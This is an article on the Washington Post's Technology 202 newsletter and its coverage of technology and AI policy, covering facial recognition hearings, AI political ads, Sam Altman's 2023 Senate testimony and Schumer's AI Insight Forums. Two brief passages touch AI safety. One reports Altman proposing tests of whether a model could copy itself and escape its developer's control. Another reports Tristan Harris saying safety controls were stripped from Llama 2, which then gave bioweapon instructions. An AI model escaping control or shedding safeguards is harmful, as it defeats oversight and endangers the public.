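# The Washington Post's Technology 202 newsletter and its coverage of AI policy

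## How the newsletter began and how it covered AI before ChatGPT, 2018 to 2022

The Technology 202 was an email newsletter about technology policy that The Washington Post launched on 4 December 2018 and sent every weekday. It covered what Congress, regulators and the White House were doing about technology companies, and how those companies tried to influence them. Cat Zakrzewski wrote it until July 2021. Cristiano Lima, who later signed as Cristiano Lima-Strong, then took over, and the Post eventually renamed the newsletter Tech Brief.

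A day's issue opened with a lead item, a piece of reporting or analysis by the newsletter's own writer. Short summaries of work from the Post and other outlets followed. Zakrzewski and Lima also wrote ordinary news stories for the Post, so an article under either name did not necessarily come from the newsletter.

The newsletter covered artificial intelligence from its first day, but AI was a minor subject for the next four years, judging by how the Post and its writers described their work. The AI question that drew the most House hearings at the time was facial recognition, software that identifies people by comparing images of their faces.

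### The "202" series and its readers

The 202 in the title is Washington's telephone area code, which the Post had already used in the names of other newsletters. According to Digiday's *The Washington Post’s newsletter brand, 202, is outgrowing the inbox*, The Technology 202 was the seventh in the series, which employed 14 people full time, twice as many as a year earlier. Roush (2018) reported in *Washington Post starts a tech newsletter* that the others included newsletters on health, finance, energy and cybersecurity. Roush gave the new newsletter's stated scope as White House and congressional technology initiatives, regulators, privacy, industry lobbying, AI and the culture of the technology business.

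The Post aimed the newsletter at people who made technology policy, lobbied on it or had to follow it for work. It hoped to reach them in Silicon Valley, Austin, New York and Boston as well as Washington, and Zakrzewski planned to report from the West Coast when Congress was out of session. The Post also had a commercial reason for the effort. A spokesperson told Digiday that readers of the 202 newsletters were much more likely than others to become paying digital subscribers. More than 30 percent of recipients opened the newsletters, compared with a benchmark of 22 percent for publishers' newsletters. The Post also published every edition on its website, and Rachel Van Dongen, who edited the series, wanted enough scoops to compete for space on the home page.

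The staff was small for a daily product. Editor & Publisher's *The Washington Post expands 202 newsletter franchise to cybersecurity, defense and technology* described a plan to hire four journalists for two newsletters: a writer for each, a researcher and a deputy editor. Zakrzewski came from The Wall Street Journal's professional service, where she had covered venture capital and start-ups. Tonya Riley, the researcher, worked on both the technology and cybersecurity newsletters. One reporter and a shared researcher couldn't fill five editions a week with original work, and they didn't try to, but they could draw on a growing technology desk. MediaPost's *'Washington Post' To Launch Evening Podcast, Tech Policy Newsletter* noted that The Post had hired reporters that autumn in Washington, San Francisco and Seattle.

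The Post also wanted to use the newsletter's readers as sources. It already ran a panel of cybersecurity executives whose opinions appeared in its cybersecurity newsletter, and Van Dongen expected to start a similar panel for technology in early 2019. The panel, called the Technology 202 Network, instead started in early 2020. MediaPost's *'WaPo' Technology 202 Network Joins Tech, Consumer, Government Leaders* reported that it had more than 100 members, all invited, and that its survey topics included AI, privacy, election integrity and new forms of transport.

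The Washington Post's *The Technology 202 Network* lists members ranging from chief executives to civil liberties lawyers. They included Google's head of government affairs, Facebook's vice president for U.S. public policy and the head of Amazon's cloud business for governments. Senators Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Mark Warner were also members, as were some of the industry's sharper critics. Because the Post picked the members and many of them lobbied for a living, surveys of the group show the views of well-connected people rather than those of experts in general.

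### An edition taken apart: 9 July 2019

Zakrzewski's edition of 9 July 2019, *Facial recognition debate expected to turn toward immigration*, is a good example of the format. Its lead item built on a scoop published over the weekend by Drew Harwell, the Post's artificial intelligence reporter. Harwell reported that officials at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants, were running facial recognition searches on the photographs in state driver's license records. Researchers at Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology had uncovered the searches.

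Zakrzewski linked the story to a House Homeland Security Committee hearing scheduled for the next day. She noted that ICE was not on the witness list, although three other agencies in the same department would testify.

Alvaro Bedoya, the Georgetown center's founding director, told her there was a good argument for calling facial recognition "the most invasive surveillance technology of the 21st century." The committee's Democratic chair, Bennie Thompson, and its top Republican, Mike Rogers, each gave the newsletter a statement. Thompson wanted full scrutiny before the government deployed the technology any further, while Rogers defended police access to license photos. She also quoted a tweet in which Representative Yvette Clarke, a Democrat, called the Trump administration xenophobic. The newsletter's own reporting was modest, but it put both leaders of the committee on record a day before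 the hearing, which was useful to anyone preparing for it.

Almost everything below the lead item was second-hand, with credit given. A section called "Bits, Nibbles and Bytes" held three summaries:

- The Wall Street Journal on an Instagram feature that used AI to warn people before they posted something offensive
- Bloomberg on Facebook's secret projects to manage its own reputation
- the Post and Bloomberg on a planned strike at an Amazon warehouse in Minnesota

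Further down were more items from government and industry, a notice of a lobbyist's new job and a calendar. The newsletter was written quickly, which led to some errors. The strike item said the workers had complained to a "National Labor Review Board," but the agency is the National Labor Relations Board.

Zakrzewski also wrote in the lead item that opposition to facial recognition had been a rare point of agreement between the parties, and that ICE's involvement could now split them. Quartz's *Congress found something to agree on* supports her point about the agreement, describing members of both parties taking turns to attack police use of the technology at a hearing that May.

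The split is harder to find in two hearings from early 2020. In January Jim Jordan, the senior Republican on the House Oversight Committee, told a hearing that the issue "transcends politics." In February the Homeland Security Committee, the panel Zakrzewski had been previewing, returned to the subject. Nextgov's *Despite public concerns, facial recognition gets traction in Congress* (2020) reports that members of both parties there endorsed the general aims of the department's screening programs for travelers, though some questioned the systems' accuracy. Two hearings are limited evidence, and Zakrzewski had hedged, but the parties came together in support of the government's programs where immigration and facial recognition overlapped most directly.

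### Previewing the January 2020 hearing

The Oversight Committee's January hearing had been postponed from December. *2019 brought new challenges to Silicon Valley*, Zakrzewski's year-end edition of The Washington Post's *The Technology 202* (19 December 2019), mentioned the postponement and the civil rights groups that objected to it. The mention appeared in an item about Democratic lawmakers who had written to the housing department about facial recognition in public housing. The item quoted their letter and credited no other outlet, so the summaries below the lead sometimes included the newsletter's own work. It also stated that no federal law regulated federal agencies' use of facial recognition.

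On the morning of the hearing, 15 January 2020, the newsletter told readers to "expect a divided group" of witnesses. It described two with opposing views in a passage reposted by the AI Now Institute, a New York University center that studies the social effects of AI. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the institute, would ask government and business to halt all use of facial recognition in sensitive social and political settings. Daniel Castro, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that promotes innovation, would warn Congress against bans and propose better oversight.

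Both descriptions match the written testimony, but the preview left out the condition for ending the proposed moratorium. Whittaker (2020), in *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)*, asked for a halt "until the risks are fully studied" and adequate regulation was in place.

The preview was also too short to include the two witnesses' reasons, which were their main point of disagreement. Whittaker argued that better accuracy would not solve the problem, because employers, landlords and police use facial recognition on people with less power than themselves, and even a perfectly accurate system can be used for racial profiling. She added that technical standards might make matters worse by letting vendors certify a product as fair regardless of how it is used. Castro (2020), in *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)*, treated accuracy as the main issue and said engineers were already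 solving it. He cited a federal study from December 2019 in which the best systems showed little or no bias. The committee's chair, Carolyn Maloney, opened the hearing with the same study but drew the opposite lesson, because it had found substantially more errors across commercial systems for women, children, the elderly and racial minorities. The two readings are compatible, since many products did not perform as well as the best ones.

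Castro's alternatives to a ban included more government testing and performance standards for systems that federal agencies buy. He also wanted a national privacy law that would override, or preempt, state laws.

The witnesses disagreed, as the newsletter had predicted, but the committee members mostly agreed. In the official record, House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)* (2020), Maloney promises to introduce and mark up a bill "in the very near future," and Jordan says that Republicans are working on one with Democrats. Jordan focused on government surveillance and did not want to hamper private companies. Whittaker thought the line between government and private use was too blurry to legislate on, since private firms build most of the systems that governments use. Biometric Update's *Congressional committee meets on business dangers of biometrics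 but talks politics* described the enthusiasm as lukewarm and predicted that the states would act sooner.

That skepticism was sound, as the first large restriction after the hearing came from a company. In June 2020, during nationwide protests over racial injustice, Amazon barred police from using its facial recognition service for a year (Vanian, 2020, *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year*). A bill to ban the technology, introduced that year, failed to advance in the Senate Judiciary Committee (Washington Examiner, *Facial recognition technology comes under congressional scrutiny*). At a House hearing in 2021, a Detroit man described how police had wrongly arrested him after the software matched him to blurry surveillance footage. Oversight was still lacking, as it had been in December 2019, and *The Technology 202* of 14 July 2021 carried the headline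 *House hearing highlights the lack of oversight of facial recognition technology*.

### Covering Amazon for Jeff Bezos's newspaper

Amazon's part in this story was awkward for the newsletter because the company's founder, Jeff Bezos, owned the Post. He had bought it for $250 million in 2013, according to WFAE's *Tech Week That Was* (2013), and he remained Amazon's chief executive until July 2021. Amazon's facial recognition service, Rekognition, was often used as an example in Congress. The American Civil Liberties Union had run photographs of members of Congress through it and got 28 false matches with people under arrest. Three of the 28 members sat on Maloney's committee. Castro defended the product, saying that the test had accepted matches at 80 percent confidence when Amazon recommended 99 percent for police work.

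The newsletter disclosed the conflict in one line. In July 2019 the item on the warehouse strike ended with a note that Bezos, Amazon's founder and chief executive, also owned the Post. In December a summary of a Post investigation into banned cannabis products on Amazon's site included the same note in parentheses, right after an Amazon representative's denial. Both notes were plain and easy to find.

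The disclosures appeared only in items that named Amazon. The July lead item on ICE and facial recognition did not name the company, so it carried no disclosure. Yet the Post had reported in October 2018 that Amazon had met ICE officials about a facial recognition system that could identify immigrants. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had that story entered in the record of the May 2019 hearing, according to the U.S. House of Representatives index of documents. Nothing in the July item suggested that ICE's license searches ran on Amazon's software, and most editors would probably have seen no need for a note. But readers would not have learned from the item that the paper's owner had a stake in how Congress treated the technology. Bezos had other business in Washington too, and Axios observed in 2021 that owning the Post complicated his position there while he was seeking special financial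 provisions for his space company, Blue Origin.

None of this is evidence that the newsletter went easy on Amazon. The cannabis investigation was unflattering to the company, because 11 of the 13 products that the Post bought and had tested contained the banned compound. Geoffrey Fowler, a former technology columnist at the Post, wrote in 2026 that nobody there had ever told him he couldn't write about Amazon, according to *The truth about covering Amazon for Washington Post* (Roush, 2026). Fowler did not write the newsletter, so his experience is only indirect evidence about it.

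### From Zakrzewski to Lima

Zakrzewski left the newsletter to become a technology policy reporter at the Post, starting on 26 July 2021. *Washington Post names Zakrzewski its tech policy reporter* (Roush, 2021) reprinted the staff announcement, in which her editors praised her coverage of antitrust, social media regulation, the digital divide and privacy but did not mention AI. Lima started the same day. He had written Morning Tech, Politico's technology policy newsletter, and the Post's hiring memo, published by Talking Biz News, listed his subjects there as antitrust, data privacy, content moderation and "emerging technologies."

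By 1 April 2022 the newsletter had more than 100,000 subscribers. At the launch, the Post had declined to give subscriber numbers for any of the 202 newsletters. If subscribers still opened the newsletter at the rate Digiday had reported for the series in 2018, about 30,000 of them opened an average edition.

*Washington Post's Technology 202 newsletter has 100K subscribers* (Roush, 2022) includes a short interview with Lima. He said that "the same questions continue to dominate the debate": whether the largest companies were stifling competition, how far to limit their collection of data, and what to do about the harms of social media. In the year ahead, he planned to watch antitrust legislation, President Biden's new regulators and social media. AI did not come up in the interview, which took place eight months before ChatGPT's release. The rush of AI bills in Congress began only in 2023.

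## Congressional hearings and early AI bills in the first half of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following spring AI had become a main subject of The Technology 202. In both the 2 May and 20 June 2023 editions, the lead item and two of the three longer summaries below it were about AI. The summaries included a Federal Trade Commission warning to companies that were cutting their AI ethics staff and a Post report on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Two editions are a small sample, but they contrast with Lima's April 2022 interview, in which AI did not come up.

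Both lead items covered a bill on the day its sponsors introduced it. In each, the newsletter's own reporting was mainly an exchange with one official.

### Clarke's bill on political ads

The 2 May edition, *AI-driven political ads are here. This lawmaker is sounding the alarm*, began with an ad attacking President Biden's reelection campaign that the Republican National Committee had released the week before. Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, responded with a bill to require political ads to disclose AI-generated content. The committee had said that it made the ad entirely with AI, but Clarke expected others to hide their use of it.

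Clarke's comments came from an interview with Isaac Stanley-Becker, a Post reporter whose news story ran the same day. Lima also quoted Sean Cooksey, then the Republican vice chairman of the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law. Cooksey told the newsletter that as AI developed, "the regulatory solutions will likely remain the same." He said the public could already learn who was behind a message from disclaimers and "stand by your ad" statements, and that the rules applied regardless of the medium.

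Cooksey predicted that the rules would not change and claimed that they were good enough. His prediction came true, partly because of him. In July 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the FEC to clarify that the law against "fraudulent misrepresentation" covers deliberately deceptive AI content in campaign ads. More than 2,000 comments followed. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* notes that 52 members of Congress jointly supported such a rule and asked for AI disclaimers. By August 2024 Cooksey was the FEC's chairman, and he told Axios (2024) that the commission would propose no new rules that year.

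The Federal Election Commission (FEC) voted on 19 September 2024 not to start writing rules on artificial intelligence. It instead adopted an interpretive rule, which explains how an agency reads existing law, according to the FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024). The rule confirmed that the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies regardless of the technology used. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Created Political Ad Use Limited by Decades-Old Law, FEC Says* (2024) gives the vote as 5 to 1, with only the Democrat Ellen Weintraub opposed. Weintraub argued that a faster commission could have issued a proper rule before the November election, according to The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns*. Commissioners Lindenbaum and Broussard supported the interpretive rule but called it "a small piece of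 the puzzle" in *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard*.

The claim that existing rules were good enough has held up much less well, and some of the best evidence against it comes from Cooksey himself. After the vote, *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey* explained that the law contains two narrow bans, both on lying about who is speaking. A candidate's campaign may not pretend to speak for another candidate or party in a way that damages them, and nobody may pose as a candidate or party to raise money.

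On Cooksey's reading, a campaign that made a fake video of its opponent confessing to a crime and put its own name on the ad generally would not break this law, because it was honest about who made the video. Independent groups have even more freedom, since the first ban does not apply to them. A voter who read the disclaimers that Cooksey had recommended to the newsletter's readers would learn who was behind the video, but not that the confession never happened. Clarke wanted voters to know that the video was made with AI.

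Cooksey thought Congress would have to change the law if it wanted the FEC to do more. He also thought fears about AI in campaigns were still mostly theoretical, because campaigns had used it so little, and that companies were already taking voluntary steps against abuse. He noted that faked images had a long history in American politics. In 1950, Senator Joseph McCarthy's staff circulated a composite photograph of Senator Millard Tydings talking with a former leader of the Communist Party. People quickly recognized it as a fake, but Tydings still lost his election.

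By the 2026 midterms, the concerns applied to real ads. By early September, researchers at Wesleyan University had identified at least 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI, which accounted for just under $80 million in spending. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports that 69 percent of those ads, accounting for 78 percent of the spending, had no disclaimer about AI. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the spending had reached $137 million by late October and that more than 70 percent of AI campaign videos lacked a disclosure.

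The true share of unlabeled ads is probably higher, because the Wesleyan researchers found some of the ads by searching for AI disclaimers, which made labeled ads easier to find. But their count includes ads that AI only enhanced, so a missing label doesn't necessarily mean an ad misled anyone.

Lima had cited one figure on labeling, from a University of Kentucky study that found labels on roughly half of AI-generated ads online. He rightly warned that the study had not covered political ads.

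It's less clear that Clarke's bill would have solved the problem. By June 2026 more than 30 states had passed laws on AI-generated media that apply to political ads, most commonly by requiring labels, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley. Yet undisclosed AI ads kept appearing, Goldin (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*. The bill would also have relied on a reluctant agency, the FEC, which the Senate version directed to define AI-generated content and write the disclaimer requirements. There was still no federal requirement to label AI in political ads in September 2026.

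Lima identified the right question when he wrote that the bill would probably renew discussion of how far existing rules already covered AI ads. Public Citizen filed its petition on that point ten weeks later. But Lima printed Cooksey's answer without a response from a Democratic commissioner or an election lawyer, either of whom could have pointed out how little the rules covered.

### Sam Altman before the Senate

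Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to Congress for the first time on 16 May 2023, before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Lima covered the hearing in a Post news story with Zakrzewski and Will Oremus, and discussed it on public radio. WBUR (2023) described him as a business reporter and did not mention the newsletter.

*CEO behind ChatGPT warns Congress AI could cause ‘harm to the world’*, the news story by Zakrzewski, Lima and Oremus, described both parties as relatively warm toward Altman, in sharp contrast to the hostile hearings that the heads of Meta and TikTok had faced. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, told reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs" in his willingness to commit to specific action. Senators from both parties were open to a new agency to regulate AI.

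The reporters were more cautious than the senators, noting that earlier plans for a technology regulator had stalled in Congress and that Republicans might not support this one. They also listed the questions Altman had avoided, including whether companies should have to disclose their training data and whether OpenAI would stop training on artists' copyrighted work without consent.

Most of the quotations match the rush transcript by Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, nearly word for word, but the headline gives a different impression from the transcript. Blumenthal asked Altman about his biggest nightmare, and Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University who was also testifying, then pointed out that Altman had never named his worst fear. Altman said he feared that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" only after Marcus's remark.

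The more important difference concerns what Altman proposed. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three specific reforms, and Altman gave three:

1. A new agency would license AI projects above a certain level of capability, and could take the license away.
2. Models would have to pass specific safety tests before release. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control.
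3. Independent experts would audit models against those standards.

The Post's story, at least as The Spokesman-Review reprinted it, mentions the agency, the tests and the audits but not licenses. It describes the agency as "charged with creating standards for the field." A licensing agency would have much more power, because it could stop a company from building or selling a model. Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, spent much of his time on licensing. He compared AI to nuclear power plants, which nobody may build without a license, and Altman agreed that an agency should be able to revoke a license.

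Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that his licensing plan was meant for much more powerful future systems, not for "what these models are capable of today." When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the law should set the threshold, Altman said the easiest measure would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, but he preferred a test based on abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He wanted to spare small companies and open-source developers, and said regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies.

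So OpenAI's chief executive was asking for strict regulation of the company's future models but not of the ones it was already selling. This is defensible if the worst dangers come from more capable systems, but it also means OpenAI was offering to give up less in the short term than Blumenthal's praise suggests. The news story left out the licensing plan, so its readers could not have worked this out.

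The story also covered little of the disagreement among the witnesses. It mentioned Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, but not her opposition to the central proposal. Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest, and to rely on existing agencies. When Graham asked her whether the country needed a new agency for AI, she said, "I don't think so." She later told Senator Cory Booker that she could imagine a need for a specialized one.

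Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, proposed letting people harmed by AI sue the companies instead of creating an agency. The reporters left out this proposal but quoted his warning that an agency might be "captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate." Marcus objected that lawsuits can take a decade or more. Hawley asked whether that was slower than Congress, and Marcus said that in some ways it was. Blumenthal was open to an agency but doubted that creating one would be enough. He told the witnesses that if it lacked money and scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around 'em."

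No news story could cover everything in a hearing of nearly three hours, and this one's main finding was accurate and has held up better than Blumenthal's assessment. The reporters treated the warm welcome as a success for Altman's "charm offensive," which had included a dinner with about 60 lawmakers the night before. Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 and warned against rules that would slow AI down. *OpenAI’s Sam Altman goes to Washington to talk AI* (Goldman, 2025) reported that he got another friendly reception.

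### The Lieu-Buck commission and the case for waiting

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a degree in computer science, attended Altman's dinner. He told Lima it was clear that night that some members of Congress "had never seen generative AI before." The remark appeared in the 20 June edition, The Washington Post's *Lawmakers propose 'blue-ribbon' AI commission*. That day, Lieu and Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, were introducing a bill to get Congress expert advice before it passed any broad law on AI.

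The bill would have created a commission of 20 people, split evenly between Democrats and Republicans. The president would appoint 8, and party leaders in the House and Senate would choose the other 12. Members would come from government, industry, civil society and computer science, and no group could hold a majority. Over two years the commission would send policymakers three reports on how to reduce the risks of AI while protecting American innovation.

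Lieu thought that generative AI might disrupt fields as different as medicine, architecture and the arts, and that nobody yet knew how. He wanted experts to advise Congress and "a little bit of time" to pass before it put "something massive into law." He thought Congress could still act in "discrete areas" such as national security, and he and Buck had already proposed a bill to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. He did not expect most members to learn how the algorithms work. He thought they needed to understand what AI systems produce and what they might do, as with the hundreds of other subjects they handle without being experts.

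Kennedy had given another reason for caution at the Altman hearing, where he asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might damage it by enthusiastically regulating it anyway.

Lima's article quoted nobody who opposed waiting, although several people had argued against it at that hearing, which he had covered five weeks earlier. Their main example was social media. Senator Dick Durbin said the government had given internet platforms "some breathing space" as a new industry, and complained that the results included child exploitation, cyberbullying and online drug sales. Blumenthal wanted Congress to act on AI "before the threats and the risks become real." Senator Chris Coons said Congress must not be as late again, because the consequences of AI would be far larger. Marcus said bad decisions made early in social media's history had become "locked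 in."

Lieu wanted time for lawmakers to learn, while Durbin was describing time that Congress had given to companies. In practice, giving lawmakers time also gives companies time, because they can keep releasing products while a commission works. Even if Congress had passed the bill immediately, the commission's two years would have lasted until mid-2025, and Congress would still have had to write and pass a law.

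A lack of expert advice may not have been what held Congress back. Lima listed earlier bills on privacy, biased algorithms and new regulators, and noted that most had not passed. Zakrzewski and colleagues blamed partisan disagreement for the failure of earlier plans for a technology agency. A commission split equally between the parties might have eased this disagreement, but it could only make recommendations.

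Congress could also have dealt with its lack of knowledge by creating an agency with permanent expert staff. Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, argued for one at the hearing because he had concluded that Congress could never keep up with technology. Unlike a commission, an agency could change its rules as AI changed. But its supporters would have to overcome the objections Hawley and Blumenthal had raised, and Congress would first need to agree on the agency's powers.

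Lawmakers could have supported both the Lieu-Buck bill and Clarke's bill on political ads, which was about as narrow as the measures Lieu thought Congress could pass without waiting for the commission. Neither became law, and the Lieu-Buck bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

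## Schumer's AI Insight Forums and lobbying by AI companies, June 2023 to 2024

In June 2023 Zakrzewski and Lima reported in the Post that many of the people teaching members of Congress about AI were executives of companies that Congress might soon regulate. The story appeared just before Senator Chuck Schumer of New York, the Democratic majority leader, announced a plan for AI legislation. Critics of his plan raised the same concern about lawmakers learning from industry executives for the rest of the year.

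### Lessons from the industry

Congress had only recently become interested in AI, according to the story, which Gulf News reprinted. Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat who took over the House AI caucus in 2018, estimated that 18 or 20 of the 435 members came to a typical meeting. By June 2023 lawmakers were crowding into briefings. Altman had amused them in May by having ChatGPT write them a speech to deliver in the chamber. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had explained the layers of computing infrastructure and software behind such systems. Half a dozen lawmakers attended a speech in which Smith proposed rules for AI.

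Altman and Smith asked for some kind of regulation. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, thought the industry should set the boundaries itself because "there's no one in the government who can get it right." Sarah West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, called this "a convenient narrative" that moved accountability from elected officials to the companies that would benefit. She also thought Altman's friendly Senate hearing showed how well his private dinner had worked.

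Leaders in both chambers also brought in professors from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to teach lawmakers about AI, and Senator Mark Warner invited a White House security official, the head of a Georgetown research center and Microsoft's chief scientific officer. But academics could also have industry ties. Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor who had briefed House members in April, was working at OpenAI by the time the story ran.

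Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, wanted to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress had defunded in the 1990s, so that members could get advice from a source with no commercial ties. Anna Lenhart, a former congressional aide, said lawmakers needed to understand a technology's effects on society but not its "nuts and bolts." Lieu, who wanted an expert commission, held a similar view. People who shared Lenhart's view said that bills already introduced on data protection and algorithm audits could address most problems with generative AI.

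Zakrzewski and Lima showed which executives had access to lawmakers. They did not identify a bill that had changed as a result, though little AI legislation existed in June 2023.

### Schumer's plan by the numbers

Schumer presented his plan, the SAFE Innovation Framework, on 21 June at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He argued that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for AI and promised "AI Insight Forums," where experts would brief senators. The Senate would then work out legislation over "months," not "years."

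The speech had few details, so Lima (2023) looked for clues in its wording in the next day's edition of The Technology 202, *Schumer's AI game plan, by the numbers*. Lima counted 22 uses of "innovation" in the speech and five more in the interview that followed. Schumer mentioned "risk" or "risks" six times and "dangers" twice. He never explicitly mentioned the European Union's AI rules, which were much further along than anything in Congress, but he warned that China could set the rules if the United States did not.

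In the speech, Schumer named 13 senators who would lead the work or had been active on AI, but Lima noted that he did not mention any of the AI bills they and others had already introduced. "In many ways, we're starting from scratch," Schumer said. Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, told Lima that such remarks erased much of the progress people had made in describing AI's harms and proposing ways to regulate it.

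Counting words is a crude way to read a policy, and this count had an obvious problem because "innovation" was part of the plan's name. Counting the plan's parts gives a different picture. Klar, writing in The Hill's technology newsletter, listed five: security, accountability, protecting foundations, explainability and innovation. The first four, which supply the letters of SAFE, are mostly about preventing harm. Still, Lima's reading held up well, because the process ended eleven months later without a call for new laws.

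In the same edition, Lima quoted the head of TechNet, a trade group whose members include Amazon, and added the usual disclosure about Bezos, which also mentioned that the Post's interim chief executive, Patty Stonesifer, sat on Amazon's board. Further down, he did not repeat the disclosure in a summary of a federal lawsuit that accused Amazon of tricking customers into Prime subscriptions, although the conflict there was more direct.

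Few other editions from the second half of 2023 are publicly available, so the Post's coverage of the forums is easiest to judge from its news stories.

### The nine forums

Schumer held the forums with Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The fullest public account is the *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), which the nonprofit news site Tech Policy Press updated throughout the series.

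| Date in 2023 | Subject | Guests | Who they included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September | AI in general | 22 | Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman |
| 24 October | Innovation | 21 | Venture capitalist Marc Andreessen; the president of the NAACP |
| 1 November | The workforce | 15 | Representatives of five labor unions; Mastercard |
| 1 November | "High impact" uses, such as finance and health | 16 | Clearview AI; the National Fair Housing Alliance |
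| 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 | Meta, Google and Microsoft; Michigan's secretary of state |
| 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 | Match Group; the Mozilla Foundation |
| 29 November | Transparency and copyright | 19 | The actors' union; the Motion Picture Association |
| 6 December | Long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios" | 17 | AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell; Anthropic |
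| 6 December | National security | 21 | Palantir; the American Civil Liberties Union |

The guest lists became more balanced after the first forum, where about 60 percent of the guests were well-known figures from technology companies. Over the first six forums, 44 of the 108 guests came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. But the last forum, on national security, favored industry again. Only three of its 21 guests came from civil liberties groups or unions, and Miller reports that the room was full of technology and defense companies asking for more government money.

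The fourth forum revisited an old argument about facial recognition. The chief executive of Clearview AI, which sells the technology, said the company's software had identified Russian soldiers in Ukraine and helped find child predators. A labor leader replied that such tools also exposed workers and protesters to surveillance. Several attendees told Miller that the executive got a notable share of the time.

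Madry returned for the eighth forum, now as OpenAI's head of preparedness. Schumer gave each guest up to 30 seconds to estimate the probability that artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities, would lead to catastrophe. Russell told Miller that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in the matter. His claim is one guest's recollection of a private conversation.

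### Reporting on a closed room

Zakrzewski discussed the first forum eight days beforehand in an interview with the Washington AI Network (2023), a group that hosts discussions of AI policy. She saw a clear advantage in having many senators sit through a full day of briefings, because at normal hearings they wander in and out and often hear only the answers to their own questions.

She thought the companies had come partly because they had learned from their mistakes with social media and partly because they hoped Congress would be friendlier than European regulators. Some executives also seemed truly afraid of what they were building. But she noticed the companies preferred to discuss rules for future AI and said less about "the products that we've got out in the market right now." Altman had drawn the same distinction in May.

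Zakrzewski correctly doubted that Congress would pass anything significant. Lawmakers didn't know where to start, the parties disagreed about how to regulate technology companies, and an election year was coming.

She also asked Schumer's aides, half-jokingly, to let reporters in. They didn't, so the Post had to rely on attendees' accounts of the meeting. Zakrzewski, Lima and DiMolfetta (2023) opened their news story with the "unanimous agreement" among the technology leaders that government needed to intervene, but immediately added that the leaders had reached little consensus on how.

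The unanimity came from a show of hands. According to Schumer's account in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*, he had asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. Supporters of a powerful new agency and supporters of a few voluntary standards could both have raised their hands. The story's second point was therefore more informative. As an example, the story reported that some guests wanted a new regulator, while others preferred to rely on existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

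The full story, which the Press Herald reprinted, also shows where the reporters got their information. Schumer briefed the press, and Musk, Altman and several senators spoke to reporters outside the room. The Post had the text of Zuckerberg's prepared remarks and an exclusive excerpt from the remarks of Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO labor federation. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, described trying to turn the discussion toward failures of systems already in use.

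The reporters relied on two anonymous sources for their account of the sharpest exchange. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the advocacy group Center for Humane Technology, said his team had spent $800 and a few hours stripping the safety controls from Meta's Llama 2 model, which anyone could download. He said the model then gave instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg answered that people could find the same information on the internet. The story also included Meta's refusal to comment and Zuckerberg's case for open models, taken from his prepared remarks.

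All of these people had reasons to present the meeting in a certain way, and unlike the May hearing, it had no transcript to check their accounts against. For later forums, Schumer's office published the guests' statements on pages such as *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, but these are a poor substitute for a record of the discussion.

On 14 September, the Post followed up with *3 takeaways from senators' private huddle with tech execs on AI*. The Benton Institute (2023), which tracks communications policy, credits the piece only to the Post, so it could have been a newsletter item or an ordinary news story.

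### The dispute over the format

Critics objected to the guest list, the exclusion of the press and the rule that senators could not question the guests at the first forum. Schumer moderated the three-hour morning session, and Rounds asked the questions after the break.

Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, made all three objections. She told reporters that her constituents "did not send me here not to ask questions." In NBC News' *Senators voice skepticism about Schumer's AI summit*, she said the executives wanted to shape regulation to keep "the current tech billionaires" dominant and should not have a forum for doing so, least of all a closed one. John Thune of South Dakota, the second-ranking Senate Republican, called the forum "flashy and high-profile" but inefficient, since committees were already holding hearings and drafting bills. Josh Hawley said that hearing from "the biggest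 monopolists in the world" was not a breakthrough, as Fortune (2023) reported.

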